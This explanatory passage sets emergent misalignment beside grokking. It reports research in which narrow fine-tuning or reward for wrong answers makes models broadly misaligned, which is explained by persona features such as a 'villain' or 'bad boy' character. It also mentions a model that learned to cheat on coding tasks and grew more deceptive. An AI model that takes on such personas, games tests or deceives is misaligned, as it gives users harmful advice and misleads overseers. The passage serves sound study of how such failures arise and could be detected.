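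One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Imitating a bad character makes the model more likely to write insecure code or give harmful advice, so fine-tuning on such answers strengthens that character. The model then shows that character's other behaviour too.

By a rough calculation, two insecure answers could be enough to make this happen. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful character as 1,000 times more likely than a villain to be the author of its answers, and that a villain is 50 times more likely to write insecure code. One insecure answer reduces the odds to 20 to 1 in the helper's favour, and a second makes the villain 2.5 times more likely than the helper. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, although it doesn't carry out this calculation.

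Experiments with reinforcement learning support the idea that the model already had a bad character to draw on. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in one subject at a time. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written answer, but training on many of the subjects still produced broad misalignment. Some of the trained models referred to themselves as a "bad boy" or a similar character in their written reasoning.

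Evidence from other models also supported the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such features in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for manipulation, deception and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as one would expect if the characters came from the original training text.

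A single persona doesn't account for all the results. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature.

### Why the model doesn't learn only the narrow task

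The persona account leaves out an important alternative. A model could learn to be a helpful assistant that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless. This persona would fit the training answers as well as a villain would, so the training data can't determine which one the model learns. The toy network with one training example has the same problem.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes 2026 work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. This resembles the explanation of grokking in which training favors the general circuit because it needs smaller weights. But for modular addition, researchers can write down both circuits and compare the size of the weights they need. Nobody has a similar description of "villain" and "helper who writes bad code" in terms of a model's weights.

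In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one dataset to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training answers equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with narrow solutions being harder to reach, although the search could easily have missed some. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the original model largely determines where the misalignment will show. However, building such a predictor requires scores from models that have already gone through the fine-tuning.

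*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a paper from November 2026, reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, and that differences between training set-ups have made it hard to test the competing explanations against each other.

### Whether reading the model would have prevented the surprise

The people who discovered grokking and emergent misalignment were not working from theories that predicted them. The later explanations differ in how much they predict. The theories of modular addition have correctly predicted ungrokking, the order in which networks learn frequencies, and the patterns for XOR. The persona account correctly implied that similar features would appear in other models, but nobody can use it to calculate how misaligned a new dataset will make a model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had to measure the share of bad data at which misalignment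 appeared, which was 25% for health answers and 75% for code.

The networks used to study grokking were tiny, and researchers could test them on every possible input, so size was not the main obstacle to understanding it. Researchers needed the idea of looking for waves, which mathematicians have used for two centuries. They could then see how the network adds and that this method had formed gradually. Explaining why training produces the method took theory, and nobody yet has a general formula for when the jump in test accuracy will come.

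GPT-4o's size was an obstacle. Wang and colleagues needed a tool that could sort through millions of features, which supports the complexity view. Inspecting the model's features could even have given some warning. When as few as 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model had become more deceptive, though it too scored zero on the main misalignment test.

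Those warnings came from researchers who already knew which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues also ranked features by how much they changed on the training data, without using any questions that revealed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. An auditor might have noticed them, but only after the fine-tuning, and would still have needed the right test questions to confirm that they caused harm.

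If researchers had had a complete catalogue of GPT-4o's features before it was fine-tuned, they would have known that the model could imitate a villain. To predict the result, they would also have needed to know how training would change the model. The catalogue would not have shown them that fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs would strengthen its tendency to imitate a villain instead of creating a separate habit of writing bad code.

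### From small networks to large ones

Parts of the explanation of modular addition carry over to large models. Kunin and colleagues cite studies that found similar wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic. When Claude added 36 and 59, one of its paths computed only the last digit, which is addition modulo 10. Someone who had studied the small networks would know what to look for in that path.

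The methods are harder to transfer to large models. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and their measures apply only to small networks on one task. The theory by Kunin and colleagues covers only two-layer networks, and they point out that real loss curves often have no visible steps. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that works for realistic models to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If so, a theory that fits modular addition perfectly may not be an early version of the one that large models need.

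Grokking and emergent misalignment differ most in their data. The whole derivation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* starts from a table of how often each answer goes with each pair of numbers, and for modular addition one simple rule determines that table. To predict emergent misalignment in the same way, theorists would need a comparable description of how insecure code, bad medical advice and fictional villains are related in the text a model learned from.
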